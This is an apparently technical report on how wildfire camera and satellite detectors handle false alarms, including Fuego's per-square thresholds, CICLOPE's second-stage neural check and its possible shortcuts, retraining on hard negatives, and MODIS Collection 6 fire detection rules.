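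Because of false alarms, these models can't yet replace the person who goes through all the footage. With the comparison frame, four of the models wrongly flagged 2.4% to 6% of clear frames. The other two flagged none, but the test included only 84 clear frames. A model that wrongly flags 1% of clear frames would have a 43% chance of making no mistakes on 84 of them, and at ALERTCalifornia's scale it would produce 70,000 false flags a day. The models could still help to search footage from around a known fire, or a small sample of footage.

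An easier option is to log scores below the alarm threshold, keep those frames and have someone review a share of them. There is evidence that some of these frames show real smoke. Lostanlen and colleagues lowered their detector's threshold to 0.01 and used a second model to classify the resulting sequences. Recall on their videos rose from 52.9% to 57.8%, while precision fell only from 92.0% to 91.2%. But a low-score log misses any fire for which the detector draws no box, like Sandireddy's worst cases, which scored 0.00. Those fires can be found only through outside evidence, such as an emergency call.

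### When the verdict is wrong

Operators also make mistakes, and haste is an obvious reason. The Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023) opens with a text message that woke Slumpff just before 3 a.m. to report a confirmed anomaly. An operator confirming an anomaly at that hour has to decide whether to send a crew, and it would be unreasonable to expect a careful training label at the same time.

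*Alarm fatigue* is the loss of attention that follows a long run of false alarms. The California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program* lists reducing fatigue among the people who watch the screens as one of the tool's purposes. Its effect on labels is easy to overlook because dismissing alarms is usually correct. If 80% of alarms are false, an operator who rejects every one without looking is right 80% of the time, so the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of attention. A better test would be to add a few recorded fires to the queue and count how many the operator rejects, clearly marking each as a drill once the operator has answered.

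If the operator mislabels 5% of the real fires and 5% of the false alarms among the first year's 800 alarms, 8 of the 160 real fires become "no fire" and 32 of the 640 false alarms become "fire". The second error does more visible damage, since 32 of the 184 alarms labeled "fire", about one in six, are then harmless scenes. The 8 lost fires are only about 1% of the alarms labeled "no fire", but an operator is most likely to reject small, pale plumes, which are also the examples most needed for training. Retraining on the wrong labels then lowers the scores of such plumes. Next year, a similar plume may not raise an alarm at all, so nobody gets a chance to correct the label. A second review should therefore start with the rejected alarms, as Pyronear's does.

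*Wildfire Smoke Detection System* notes that even people struggle to recognise smoke in single frames from FIgLib. More annotators won't fix that, but more frames might, because real smoke appears at a fixed point, grows and drifts, as Pyronear's *Smoke is a behavior* explains. An operator who can't tell needs an "uncertain" button. Without one, haze that nobody could identify will enter the training data under whichever label the operator happened to choose. An uncertain sequence can stay out of training until later frames or a fire record show whether it was smoke.

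When a camera detects smoke from a permitted burn by a farmer or forestry crew, the operator can correctly decide that nobody needs to go. This is a nuisance alarm, like one from a grill, but the scene shouldn't be labeled a hard negative because the smoke is real. The operator therefore has to record separately whether there is smoke and whether it needs a response.

| Scene | Smoke? | Response? | Training label |
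| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildfire | Yes | Yes | Smoke |
| Permitted burn | Yes | No | Smoke, with a note that it was permitted |
| Fog or dust | No | No | No smoke |
| Unresolved haze | Unknown | Depends on the risk | None yet |

Pyronear's category for other smoke preserves this distinction, as long as whoever trains the model doesn't merge that category with the false positives. ALERTCalifornia's operators can probably make the distinction too, since Mori reports that crews learn from the camera views whether they are going to a prescribed burn or a wildfire. There is no public information on whether ALERTCalifornia's training data keeps the distinction.

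Permitted burns are best handled after the model raises an alarm, by comparing the alarm with the permits for that day and location. The operator then sees the alarm with the permit beside it. Suppressing the alarm would be risky, because a permitted burn can get out of control, and the first sign may be a second column of smoke a few hundred metres from the permitted burn.

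## Retraining and threshold adjustment in the Fuego wildfire cameras

ALERTCalifornia and Pyronear both collect corrected alarms, but there is little public information about how those corrections affected their detectors. Fuego, an older and smaller project, is better documented. *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning* (Govil, Welch and colleagues, 2020) describes this prototype, which looked for smoke in pictures from 65 fixed cameras on mountain tops in Southern California. Its developers retrained the model on false alarms and raised the threshold for the parts of a picture that kept causing them. The model is now dated, but both methods are still in use.

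### Adding false alarms to the "no smoke" data

Fuego's neural network accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software cuts each frame of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels into slightly overlapping squares of that size. The squares are much like SmokeyNet's tiles, but Fuego scores each one separately. In the 2019 trial, each frame had about 74 squares, and one square above the threshold was enough for an alarm. The network classified 99.67% of the squares in its validation data correctly. If it were equally accurate on real frames and its errors were independent, about 22% of smoke-free frames would still trigger a false alarm.

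The team shifted and mirrored about 8,500 images of early smoke to make about 85,000 smoke squares for training. It added a similar number of squares without smoke, deliberately including fog and clouds. The first few models still raised many false alarms, so the team added these to the "no smoke" data and retrained the model, repeating this every few weeks.

The smoke data hardly changed in the meantime, so Govil and colleagues credit the better "no smoke" data with "dramatically improved accuracy". They give no false-alarm rate or recall for the successive versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown, as is whether later versions missed real fires that earlier ones would have caught. Govil later added in *Lessons learned from operating a public wildfire detection system* (2021) that people checked the false alarms before they went into the training data, as Pyronear's reviewers do.

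### How a hard negative moves the decision boundary

The last layer of such a network adds up the features it has found, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum z into a score p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The *decision boundary* runs through all the images for which z is 0 and the score is 0.5. Suppose that only two features matter: haze (h), meaning how pale and grey the square is, and column (c), meaning how much it looks like something rising from a point. Let the model start with

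z = 4h + 2c − 3

A fog bank with full haze and no column then becomes a hard negative as follows.

1. The model computes z = 4 − 3 = 1 and a score of 0.73, which is a false alarm.
2. A person labels the square "no smoke", so the correct score is 0.
3. The training program takes the difference, 0.73. For a bare hillside with a score of 0.05 the difference is only 0.05, so the fog changes the weights about 15 times as strongly.
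4. The program multiplies the difference by each feature's value and by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from that feature's weight. The haze weight falls from 4 to 3.63, and the constant falls from −3 to −3.37. The column weight stays at 2 because the fog has no column.
5. The program scores the fog again and repeats the step.

| Square | Haze | Column | Score before | After one step | After two steps |
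| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare hillside | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fog bank | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Young plume | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Full plume | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

After two steps, the model no longer flags the fog, but it also misses the young plume, which it began missing one step earlier. It still detects the full plume, so a test with only large, obvious plumes would not reveal this problem.

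The remedy is to train on young plumes in the same round. This raises the haze weight again, but it also raises the column weight, which training on the fog doesn't lower. With enough rounds the model can reach something like z = 2h + 10c − 2.5, which gives the fog a score of 0.38 and the young plume 0.75.

Retraining on false alarms only works if the model can find a feature that distinguishes them from smoke. If it can't, the best it can do is learn the proportions in the training data. For example, if 100 squares of thin smoke and 50 squares of fog look the same to the model, the best score for all of them is 100 / 150, or 0.67, so it raises an alarm for each. Adding another 150 fog squares from the same camera lowers the best score to 100 / 300, or 0.33, and the model now misses all 100 plumes, even though every new label was correct. Keeping the "smoke" and "no smoke" sets equal in size,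 as Fuego's team did, doesn't prevent this, because fog can still displace other harmless scenes in the "no smoke" set. It would be better to limit the number of near-identical squares from one camera and to look for examples of smoke from that camera in similar weather.

Govil and colleagues show one smoke image that Fuego missed, and they guess that the smoke resembled fog. It is unknown whether the fog in the training data caused this miss, but one would expect misses like it.

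### Newer experiments with harder negatives

The closest modern test uses the same camera network. In *Scalable Automated Video Labeling for Early Wildfire Smoke Detection*, Nagaraja, Zhao and Bartos trained two detectors on two public datasets. They then trained new versions on a much larger collection, after removing clouds that the labelling software had wrongly labelled as smoke. They ran all four detectors on 144 videos of fires from 2023 to 2025.

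| Detector and training data | Videos with a false alarm | Videos with no detection | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-DETR, public data | 37 | 13 | 5.6 min |
| RT-DETR, larger data | 10 | 23 | 7.0 min |
| YOLOv11x, public data | 18 | 22 | 8.6 min |
| YOLOv11x, larger data | 4 | 30 | 10.8 min |

False alarms fell by about three quarters, but more fires went undetected and the alarms came later. The fog example shows the same pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives, since the larger collection also added some 88,000 frames with smoke. The increase in missed fires may also be smaller than it looks, because the paper seems to put each video in only one category, and some fires that the first versions missed may be among the videos with false alarms. In another comparison in the paper, the newer RT-DETR has 6 false alarms and 27 misses, a slightly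 different count but the same pattern.

*A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) trained detectors of river litter on datasets with between 0% and 40% negative images. Recall was highest at 20%, where the larger of the two detectors improved in both precision (from 0.491 to 0.704) and recall (from 0.529 to 0.630). Some negatives can therefore help a model find more real objects, but a larger share can reverse part of that gain. There's no reason to think that 20% is also the right share for smoke.

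Other developers have changed how the model learns from hard negatives. In *STV-FSANet*, Ghimire, Kim and colleagues (2026) put hard negatives in a separate class, "false fire/smoke", so that a fog bank and an empty hillside don't get the same label. Their model, which classifies short tracked sequences from 1,347 source videos, rejected 90.2% of the false fire/smoke sequences and classified 97.09% of all sequences correctly.

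Muksimova and Umirzakova (2026), in *Detecting Wildfire Smoke Onset from Fixed View Camera Networks*, trained their model, EARL, with competing penalties for false alarms on harmless frames, including hard negatives, and for late alarms on real fires. When they replaced this objective with an ordinary one, the average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.2 minutes, but the F1 score fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%. A team that retrains on false alarms and then checks only the F1 score could easily miss a similar increase in delay.

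Fuego's developers added false alarms to the existing training data, so the old smoke images could still counterbalance the new fog images. Updating a finished model on the new errors alone is faster, but the model can lose accuracy on what it learned earlier. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) trained a model on three industrial monitoring tasks in sequence. The F1 score on the first task, a boiler, fell from 1.000 to 0.821 after training on the other two. A standard safeguard, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, hardly reduced the average loss, which was 0.135 with it and 0.139 without it.

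Forecasts of a correction's benefits often leave out the fires that the corrected model might newly miss. Dewangan and colleagues calculated that SmokeyNet's precision would rise from 89.8% to 94.8% without its false alarms from low clouds. This is a best case because it assumes the model would still detect every fire it detected before.

### A threshold for each square and hour

Retraining didn't remove all of Fuego's repeated false alarms. Some squares scored high at about the same time every day because of fog, sunlight on a reflecting surface, or smog. The developers therefore gave each square its own threshold. The software finds m, the square's highest score over the last three days in a two-hour window around the current time of day, and sets

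threshold = (m + 1) / 2

A new score must exceed a threshold halfway between the old maximum score, m, and 1, which is (m + 1) / 2. If m is 0, the threshold is the usual 0.5. If m is 0.4, it is 0.7, and if m is 0.9, it is 0.95.

This rule is more sensible than raising the threshold everywhere. If the scores are calibrated, a general threshold of 0.95 is justified only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed fire. But in a square where fog scores 0.9 every morning, another 0.9 is weak evidence of fire, however bad each kind of error is. The rule roughly corrects for that without affecting other squares. It needs a camera with a fixed view, so it wouldn't transfer directly to ALERTCalifornia's rotating cameras.

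The rule reduced false alarms by 30%. Govil and colleagues give no figure for missed fires or delayed detections, and they say they chose the three days and two hours arbitrarily.

Using the maximum makes the threshold sensitive to single outliers. At one picture a minute, m is the highest of about 360 scores, so one glint that scores 0.9 raises the threshold to 0.95 for that part of the day until the glint's score drops out of the three-day history. Fuego used the maximum, although Dewangan and colleagues describe the rule as based on the *average* prediction. An average would be much more stable, since one spike among 360 scores barely changes it.

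### How yesterday's fire can hide today's

The rule uses past scores to set the threshold, regardless of whether a fire was confirmed, so a real fire raises it just as fog does. Suppose smoke in one square scores 0.96 at 2 p.m. on Monday and a crew puts the fire out. At the same time on Tuesday, the threshold for that square is 0.98. A new plume with a score of 0.90 raises no alarm, although it would easily have passed the normal threshold. The developers accepted some missed alarms because they didn't want to report flare-ups of fires that crews were already watching. But a square can cover a lot of hillside, and the new smoke may come from a different fire.

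A slow fire can even hide itself. Lightning sometimes leaves a tree smouldering for days. Imagine that its smoke grows a little each day, with these highest scores in the early afternoon:

| Day | Score | Threshold from earlier days | Alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 0.45 | 0.50 | No |
| Tuesday | 0.70 | 0.725 | No |
| Wednesday | 0.84 | 0.85 | No |
| Thursday | 0.91 | 0.92 | No |

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the alarm would have gone off on Tuesday. These scores are contrived, and scores for real smoke would probably jump faster at some point, but the rule allows a sequence like this one.

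Fuego can also fail to report a real fire because it limits repeat notifications. After an alarm, it sends no more notifications from that camera until an hour has passed without detectable smoke. This spares people dozens of messages about one fire, but a second fire in the same view goes unreported, and a lingering cloud that the model mistakes for smoke can suppress all notifications from the camera.

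Volunteers from the Forest Fire Lookout Association in San Diego were already reviewing Fuego's notifications, so the software could have used their verdicts to leave the scores of confirmed fires out of m. That would deal with Monday's fire in the first example, but not with the smouldering tree, which never raised an alarm and so was never reviewed. An upper limit on the threshold would help with the tree, but it would also cause some false alarms.

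The team could also have measured how many smoke images were missed because of the rule. The camera network archives a picture from every camera every minute, and the developers knew the time and place of thousands of smoke images. For each image, they could have scored the same squares over the previous three days and calculated the threshold. They could then have counted the images that passed 0.5 but failed the raised threshold. Sandireddy's method, which also starts from known fires, can lower a threshold as well as raise it. For a target of 5% misses, its typical thresholds for two detectors were 0.277 and 0.420. Fuego's rule can only raise a threshold from 0.5, so it can't increase sensitivity in squares that usually score low.

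In EARL's version of local adjustment, the model predicts how each part of the picture should develop and measures how far the real picture differs from the prediction. It then compares that difference with what is normal for that part of the picture, camera and time of day, which it learns from footage without fires. In a simplified version that uses Fuego's scores, a foggy square might average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so a score of 0.90 is only two standard deviations above normal. In a quiet square with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a score of 0.30, which Fuego would ignore, is 14 standard deviations above normal and deserves attention.

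Muksimova and Umirzakova tested this adjustment on cameras that were new to the model. On Pyronear's dataset, it cut false alarms from 0.73 to 0.58 per camera per day while recall rose from 69.7% to 72.8%. On a second dataset, false alarms fell from 0.82 to 0.66 and recall rose from 66.8% to 69.6%. A local adjustment can therefore reduce false alarms without missing more fires, but it requires footage that someone has confirmed is free of fire.

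### Fuego's results

Govil and colleagues counted what passed each stage of the system from 23 to 31 October 2019, a period that included a few days of high fire danger.

| Stage | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Images scanned | 184,160 |
| Squares scored | 13,568,602 |
| Squares with a score above 0.5 | 5,273 |
| Images with a square above its own threshold | 1,873 |
| Notifications, after suppressing repeats | 494 |
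| Notifications that showed smoke from real fires | 103 |

The other 391 notifications were false, mostly because of clouds. That is 43 a day, or 0.66 per camera per day. The 103 real notifications came from fewer than 103 fires, because several cameras sometimes recorded the same fire. As Dewangan and colleagues point out, there is no count of the fires that Fuego missed.

If the 30% reduction applied to these notifications, there would have been about 559 false ones without the threshold rule, so the rule saved people about 168 checks in nine days. If a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, hiding two fires in that time would have outweighed this benefit.

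The developers also tested Fuego on 250 separate images, many of them deliberately difficult. It found smoke in 86 of 100 smoke images and wrongly flagged 8 of 150 clear ones. The 86% detection rate is the closest figure to a recall for Fuego, but it appears to describe the network alone, without the raised thresholds. It is probably too high even for the network, because the team removed only the training images taken within 10 minutes of a test image and left others from the same fire in the training set.

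The team planned to test later versions on the same images. That makes versions easy to compare, as long as no misclassified test images are added to the training data. Dewangan and colleagues considered retraining SmokeyNet on false alarms from their own held-out images, and concluded that they would first have to split those images in two and keep one half out of training.

### ForestWatch and Fuego's later filters

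Govil and colleagues compare Fuego with ForestWatch, a commercial smoke detector that CAL FIRE and some local agencies had tried and abandoned because of its false alarms. In a trial in Alberta, Canada, ForestWatch began with more than 300 false alarms a day. Adjusting the camera settings cut that to between 10 and 30, a reduction of at least 90%, compared with Fuego's 30%. This correction was applied before the model and the threshold. Again, there is no figure for how it affected the detection of real fires. Schroeder (2004), in *Operational trial of the Forest Watch automated wildfire smoke detection system*, lists satellite communication and the use of existing towers among the trial's other aims.

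The claim that Fuego did at least ten times better than ForestWatch is doubtful. Fuego's 0.66 false alarms per day is a rate per camera, while the 10 to 30 appear to be for the whole ForestWatch system, and Govil and colleagues don't say how many cameras it had. *A second operational trial of the ForestWatch automated smoke-detection system* (Ault, Thomasson and Hsieh, 2005) describes a later trial with ten cameras. If the first trial also had ten, ForestWatch raised one to three false alarms per camera per day, or about 1.5 to 4.5 times Fuego's rate. Work on both lines continued, and in 2022 Alberta tried out six systems, including ForestWatch and one from Fireball, the company of one of Fuego's developers, according to FPInnovations' *Rising to the challenge to detect wildfires early*.

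Kinshuk Govil, Fuego's lead developer, later ran a public version with the non-profit Open Climate Tech, starting in May 2020. It kept the threshold rule, but Govil added filters after finding that users tolerate fewer false alarms than they say they do. One filter removes the sky well above the horizon, as SmokeyNet does. Another scores four more squares, shifted diagonally around each square that the model flags, and drops the alarm if none scores above 0.5. After a year, Govil reported 20 false alarms a day from 100 cameras, or 0.2 per camera, less than a third of the 2019 rate. More than a dozen times, the system had also detected a fire before a local fire agency first reported it.

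His account has no recall figure either, and filters can reject correct detections. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tested filters for colour, confidence and size on single images. The filters cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% of harmless images, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6%, and the colour filter alone caused more than half of the wrongly rejected detections. On video, where the system could check whether a detection persisted, false alarms fell from 52% to 4% of 25 harmless clips, and the system still found 23 of 24 fires.

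## Adding a second check trained on past alarms: Portugal's CICLOPE system

Govil's later filters reject alarms by fixed rules. A team can also train a neural network to reject false alarms, using past alarms that people have sorted into true and false. In 2024, researchers proposed this for CICLOPE, a Portuguese network of wildfire cameras. INOV, the research institute behind the network, reports on its *CICLOPE* page that the system had 144 towers and more than 50 control centres in 2023 and covered 4 million hectares, or 45% of mainland Portugal.

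### A brightness rule and its false alarms

CICLOPE's detector follows a written rule that marks any part of the picture that suddenly becomes brighter or darker. The rule reacts to smoke, which looks pale against a dark hillside and dark against a bright sky, but also to clouds, fog and moving shadows. Each alarm appears with a sound on a control centre's screen, and an operator confirms or rejects it. Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira (2024) report in *Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning* that the rule finds most fires, but they give no recall figure. They also describe a "flood" of false alarms that hides the real ones and makes operators trust the system less.

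Making the rule less sensitive would produce fewer alarms, but the system would probably miss thin, early smoke first, because it changes the brightness least. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore keep the rule unchanged and add a second check, which works in four steps.

1. The program takes a flagged frame and the box that the rule drew around the suspicious region.
2. It cuts out the box with a margin and resizes the result to 224 by 224 pixels.
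3. Two networks describe this crop as lists of numbers. One, DenseNet, had already learned general visual features from a large collection of ordinary photographs. The other is smaller and learned only from CICLOPE's crops.
4. A final layer combines the two lists into a score. If it is at least 0.5, the check confirms the alarm.

The researchers had four sets of images, which people had sorted by hand, so any mistaken verdicts went into the training data too.

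| Image set | Images | Alarm | Who or what drew the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Castelo Branco | 538 | True | The detector |
| Fires, 2020 | 4,504 | True | A person |
| Leiria, clouds and fog | 3,231 | False | The detector |
| Leiria, fields and forest | 718 | False | The detector |

They used 70% of each set for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for the final test.

### What 99.7% and 0.20% mean

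The check classified 99.7% of the test images correctly. According to Goncalves's master's thesis, on which the paper is based, that was 900 of 903 images, and the three errors were one false alarm and two missed fires. DenseNet alone got 99.3%, or about six errors, so adding the second network reduced the errors by about three.

The reported "false alarm rate" of 0.20% is the share of confirmed alarms that were false. It is FP / (TP + FP), or 1 / (505 + 1), where TP and FP are the numbers of real and false alarms that the check confirmed. Like precision, it depends on the base rate. The check let through 1 of the 396 false alarms, or 0.25%. The two figures are close only because 56% of the test alarms were real.

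If the rule raised 9,000 alarms in a season and only 90 were real, the check, at its tested rates, would confirm nearly all of the 90 and let through about 22 of the 8,910 false ones. About a fifth of the confirmed alarms would then be false, which is a hundred times the published rate but still a huge improvement for the operators.

One error is also too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely. One error in 396 images is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, which would let through about 125 false alarms in the same season. That upper limit could be higher if the images are not independent.

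Goncalves also gave clouds and fields separate labels, much as STV-FSANet does with its hard negatives. With three labels instead of two, DenseNet's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.8%, and the paper concludes that two labels work better. But some of the drop may come from clouds labelled as fields, which is harmless because neither needs a crew. The share of confirmed alarms that were false hardly changed, at 0.78% with three labels and 0.79% with two.

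### Sorting the alarms without looking for smoke

A network can use any feature that separates the two labels in its training data, even one that is not part of what it is supposed to recognise. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*, and CICLOPE's data contains several.

The detector's boxes covered 1,930 pixels on average, while the hand-drawn ones covered 43,095. To make the crops more alike, the researchers added 150 pixels to every side of the detector's boxes and 5 to every side of the hand-drawn ones. If the boxes are roughly square, this makes the detector's crops larger than the hand-drawn ones. A detector box about 44 pixels wide becomes a crop 344 pixels wide, while a hand-drawn box about 208 pixels wide becomes a crop 218 pixels wide. The boxed object then fills about an eighth of the width of the first crop and nearly all of the second.

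All the false alarms have detector boxes, and 89% of the true alarms have hand-drawn boxes. A network that only learned to tell the two kinds of box apart, and labelled the hand-drawn ones smoke, would therefore classify 94% of the images correctly.

Box size can't explain the whole result, because the network correctly classified at least 53 of the test set's 55 true alarms from Castelo Branco, which have detector boxes. But it could have used location to classify these, since every false alarm comes from Leiria. If the network could recognise Leiria's landscape as well as detector boxes, the rule "a detector box in Leiria is a false alarm, and everything else is smoke" would sort all 8,991 images correctly.

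The network could also learn to separate true alarms from false ones by signs of the time of day and the season. Most false alarms occurred between 8 and 10 in the morning, when fog is common and a low sun casts long shadows, while true alarms were most common between 11 and 5. Of the 5,042 true alarms, 2,938 date from November, whereas the false ones are concentrated between May and October. The network doesn't receive the date or time, but shadows and the colour of the vegetation are visible in the images.

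In one of the paper's comparisons, DenseNet still classified 98.1% of images correctly when it received whole frames instead of crops. The program shrank these frames to 224 by 224 pixels, so a 44-pixel region in a frame 1,920 pixels wide would end up about five pixels across. A small plume is hard to see after that reduction, although a valley full of fog is still easy to see. The network therefore probably relied on the scenery or the weather for some of the images.

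In the examples Gonçalves and colleagues give, heat maps of the smaller network's decisions show it responding to the smoke column, which is some evidence against its relying on shortcuts. But smoke fills most of a tight crop, so there is little else for the heat map to highlight. The network may well use both the smoke and the shortcuts, and the heat maps can't show how much it depends on each.

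The shortcuts would matter most for a fire in Leiria at 8:30 a.m. The rule would draw a small box around the fire, and the box's size, the location and the morning light would all suggest a false alarm.

The researchers then raised the threshold for confirming a fire before 10 a.m. from 0.5 to 0.6. This removed the only false alarm in the test set and raised the accuracy to 99.8%, so the entire gain comes from one image. Goncalves had also plotted the test scores by hour before setting the new threshold, so the resulting false-alarm rate of zero isn't an independent result. Fuego's rule was more selective, since it raised the threshold only for squares that had recently scored high at that time of day.

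### Splitting the test by date and place

The 70/20/10 split may have made the test even easier. The images come from only 195 days, and one day in October 2021 supplied 405 of them. If the split ignored dates, about 280 of those went into training and about 40 into the test. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions keeping all images from the same day or fire in the same subset, as Pyronear's team did for its dataset.

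A split by date would train the check on earlier seasons and test it on a later one. If accuracy fell, near-identical frames in the training and test data had probably inflated the original result, or the weather had changed. A split by place would keep some towers out of training and test the check on those. If accuracy held up in the first test but fell in the second, the check had learned features specific to the towers it was trained on. It could still be useful at those towers, but each new tower would need its own sorted alarms before anyone relied on the check. This is a practical concern for CICLOPE, whose coverage grew from 2.7 million hectares at the end of 2022 to 4 million in 2023.

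The present data can't be properly split by place, because Leiria has no labelled true alarms and Castelo Branco has no false ones. The team would need to add both, and CICLOPE's archives surely hold them. The team could also run the old rule over the 4,504 images with hand-drawn boxes and use the boxes it draws instead. Any fire for which the rule draws no box would be a miss by the first stage and wouldn't belong in a test of the second.

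Another method is to remove a suspected shortcut and repeat the test, as *AI4Fire* did with its general-purpose models. In the first test, an earlier, smoke-free reference frame helped each of the six models find between 4 and 21 more smoke frames, but four also wrongly flagged more clear frames.

But the reference was 44 to 80 minutes older than the smoke frames and 9 to 30 minutes older than the clear ones, and each frame had its time printed on it, so a model could have used the time gap to tell them apart. The researchers reran 168 of the frames with equal time gaps and the printed times hidden. Across the six models, recall still rose by 6.3 percentage points. The average of recall and the share of clear frames correctly passed rose by 2.4 points, with an uncertainty range that reached down to zero.

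In the rerun, accuracy fell much more for a simple program that looks for differences between the two frames, a method somewhat like CICLOPE's rule. It dropped from 72.6% to 53.6%, little better than guessing. The program had apparently been detecting how much the scene changes in an hour.

### Multiplying the recall of two stages

A second check sees only what the first stage flags, so it can remove alarms but can't recover a missed fire. When an alarm has to pass both stages,

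combined recall = recall of the first stage × share of those fires that the second stage confirms

The 9,000 alarms from the earlier example show the effect. Suppose 100 fires start in view of the cameras and the rule detects 90 of them. The last column assumes that the check does worse on new towers than it did in the test, confirming 90% of the real alarms and letting through 5% of the false ones.

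| | Rule alone | With the check, as tested | With a weaker check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fires that reach an operator | 90 | 89.6 | 81 |
| False alarms that reach an operator | 8,910 | 22 | 446 |
| Combined recall | 90% | 89.6% | 81% |

The weaker check misses nine fires and spares the operators 8,464 false alarms, or about 940 for each missed fire. If it takes ten seconds to dismiss a false alarm, the check saves about two and a half hours of work per missed fire. Hardly any fire service would miss a fire to save that much work if its operators caught every real alarm among the false ones.

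Operators probably don't catch every real alarm. An operator who sorts through 9,000 alarms and overlooks one in ten of the real ones also has a recall of 90% as a second stage, and a tired operator may do worse. A fair comparison would set the check against the operators as they work now, but Gonçalves and colleagues give no figure for the operators.

A fire that the second check wrongly rejects may still be caught later, because fires usually stay in view for more than one frame. If the rule flags the plume again a few minutes later and the check accepts it, the system raises a late alarm instead of missing the fire. But the check may reject the same plume again for the same reason, so two rejections in a row are more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

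The second stage's training images also cover only some kinds of smoke. If engineers make the first-stage rule more sensitive so that it catches fainter plumes, the second stage may reject those plumes. Any change to the first stage therefore calls for a new test of both stages together.

### Two neural networks in sequence

Nagaraja and colleagues designed their two smoke detectors to work in sequence. RT-DETR gives a quick first warning, and the more cautious YOLOv11x confirms it. The team kept the 144 test fires from 2023 to 2025 out of training, so their test data, unlike CICLOPE's, are separated from the training data by date. RT-DETR found 94% of the marked smoke in a random sample of the training collection, but detected 111 of the 144 later fires, or 77%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of marked smoke and the other a share of fires, and the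 later footage includes fires at night and in fog. Even so, a drop like this is a good reason to distrust a test on randomly chosen images.

YOLOv11x detected 110 of the 144 fires. Nagaraja and colleagues scored the two detectors separately and give no combined recall. Their counts put the number of fires detected by both between 77 and 110 (53% to 76%). The number is probably near the top of that range if the detectors tend to miss the same fires. Of the 30 YOLOv11x misses classified by condition, 14 were at night and five in fog, but seven were in clear daylight.

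The delay also depends on both detectors. The abstract gives only RT-DETR's average, but a confirmed alarm has to wait for YOLOv11x, which took almost four minutes longer on average. The abstract also reports no false positives in this footage, although each detector produced some on its own. The claim could still be true of the pair if they never raised a false alarm for the same cloud at the same time.

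Ideally, a second stage confirms the real fires that the first stage detects and rejects its false alarms from fog. Two networks trained on the same images may be too similar to do this. RT-DETR and the other network both raised more false alarms when there was more cloud, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.22 respectively. CICLOPE has an advantage here because it combines a brightness rule with a trained network, and the two are likely to make different mistakes.

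The general-purpose models in *AI4Fire* would be poor second checks if they did no better on flagged alarms than on its test frames. With a reference frame, the best of them found 74% of the smoke frames. At that rate, a second check would reduce a first-stage recall of 90% to 67%. The models might do better on real alarms, since a plume that a detector has already flagged is probably easier to see than an average one.

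### Switching the check off

CICLOPE's rule is unchanged, so switching off the second check restores the old system exactly. Operators could also switch it off for a single tower, or on days of extreme fire danger when they would rather see every alarm. They would then get as many alarms as before, and might be out of practice at dealing with them.

The same separation makes the check easy to try out. The 2024 paper leaves large field tests for later, and Goncalves recommends starting in *shadow mode*, in which the check scores every live alarm without changing what operators see. In the next stage, its result would appear beside each alarm. It would begin to remove alarms by itself only if that went well. During the first two stages, people still judge every alarm, so the team can count how many real ones the check would have dismissed.

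That count ends when the check starts removing alarms, because operators no longer see the dismissed alarms and can't judge them. Operators could review a random 5% of them, but if the weaker check dismissed nine real fires in a season, the sample would contain none of those fires 63% of the time. Comparing all the dismissed alarms with emergency calls would find more, as long as CICLOPE keeps the dismissed alarms. It should also be easier than searching for a fire that the rule never flagged, since each dismissed alarm already has a time, a camera and a box around the smoke.

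## Revising a satellite fire algorithm after known false alarms: MODIS Collection 6

Gonçalves and colleagues tested CICLOPE's second check on a random tenth of their own images. After a correction to NASA's satellite fire detector, researchers tested it much more rigorously, using sharper images of the same fires from around the world.

The detector uses data from MODIS, an infrared and visible-light sensor on the Terra and Aqua satellites. It has mapped fires since 2000 in pixels about a kilometre wide, and it follows written rules instead of using a neural network. NASA calls each version of the data a *collection*. In Collection 5, the detector had two known faults: it flagged small clearings in tropical forest as fires, and it missed parts of large fires under thick smoke. *The collection 6 MODIS active fire detection algorithm and fire products* (Giglio, Schroeder and Justice, 2016)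 describes how both were corrected in Collection 6, which NASA began producing in May 2015.

### How a clearing passes for a fire

MODIS measures infrared radiation at wavelengths of about 4 and 11 micrometres, and the algorithm converts the readings to temperatures in kelvin (K), T4 and T11. Flames at 900 K emit about 3,000 times as much radiation as ground at 300 K (27 °C) at 4 micrometres, but only about 24 times as much at 11 micrometres. A small fire therefore raises a pixel's T4 far more than its T11. For example, 280 square metres of flame in a square kilometre would raise T4 from 300 K to 316 K, but T11 by less than 0.5 K.

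By day, the algorithm checks each land pixel in five steps.

1. It discards pixels covered by cloud.
2. It keeps as candidates only pixels whose T4, and whose difference T4 − T11, exceed a starting threshold.
3. It calculates the average and the typical spread of the surrounding pixels, in a window of up to 21 by 21.
4. It provisionally marks a candidate as fire if T4 is above 360 K, or if the pixel stands out from its surroundings. To stand out, its T4 must exceed the average by more than 3 times the spread. Its T4 − T11 must exceed the average by more than 3.5 times the spread and by more than 6 K. It must also pass one of two further checks, on T11 or on hot pixels nearby.
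5. It applies rejection tests for known false alarms, such as sun glint, coastlines and the edges of deserts.

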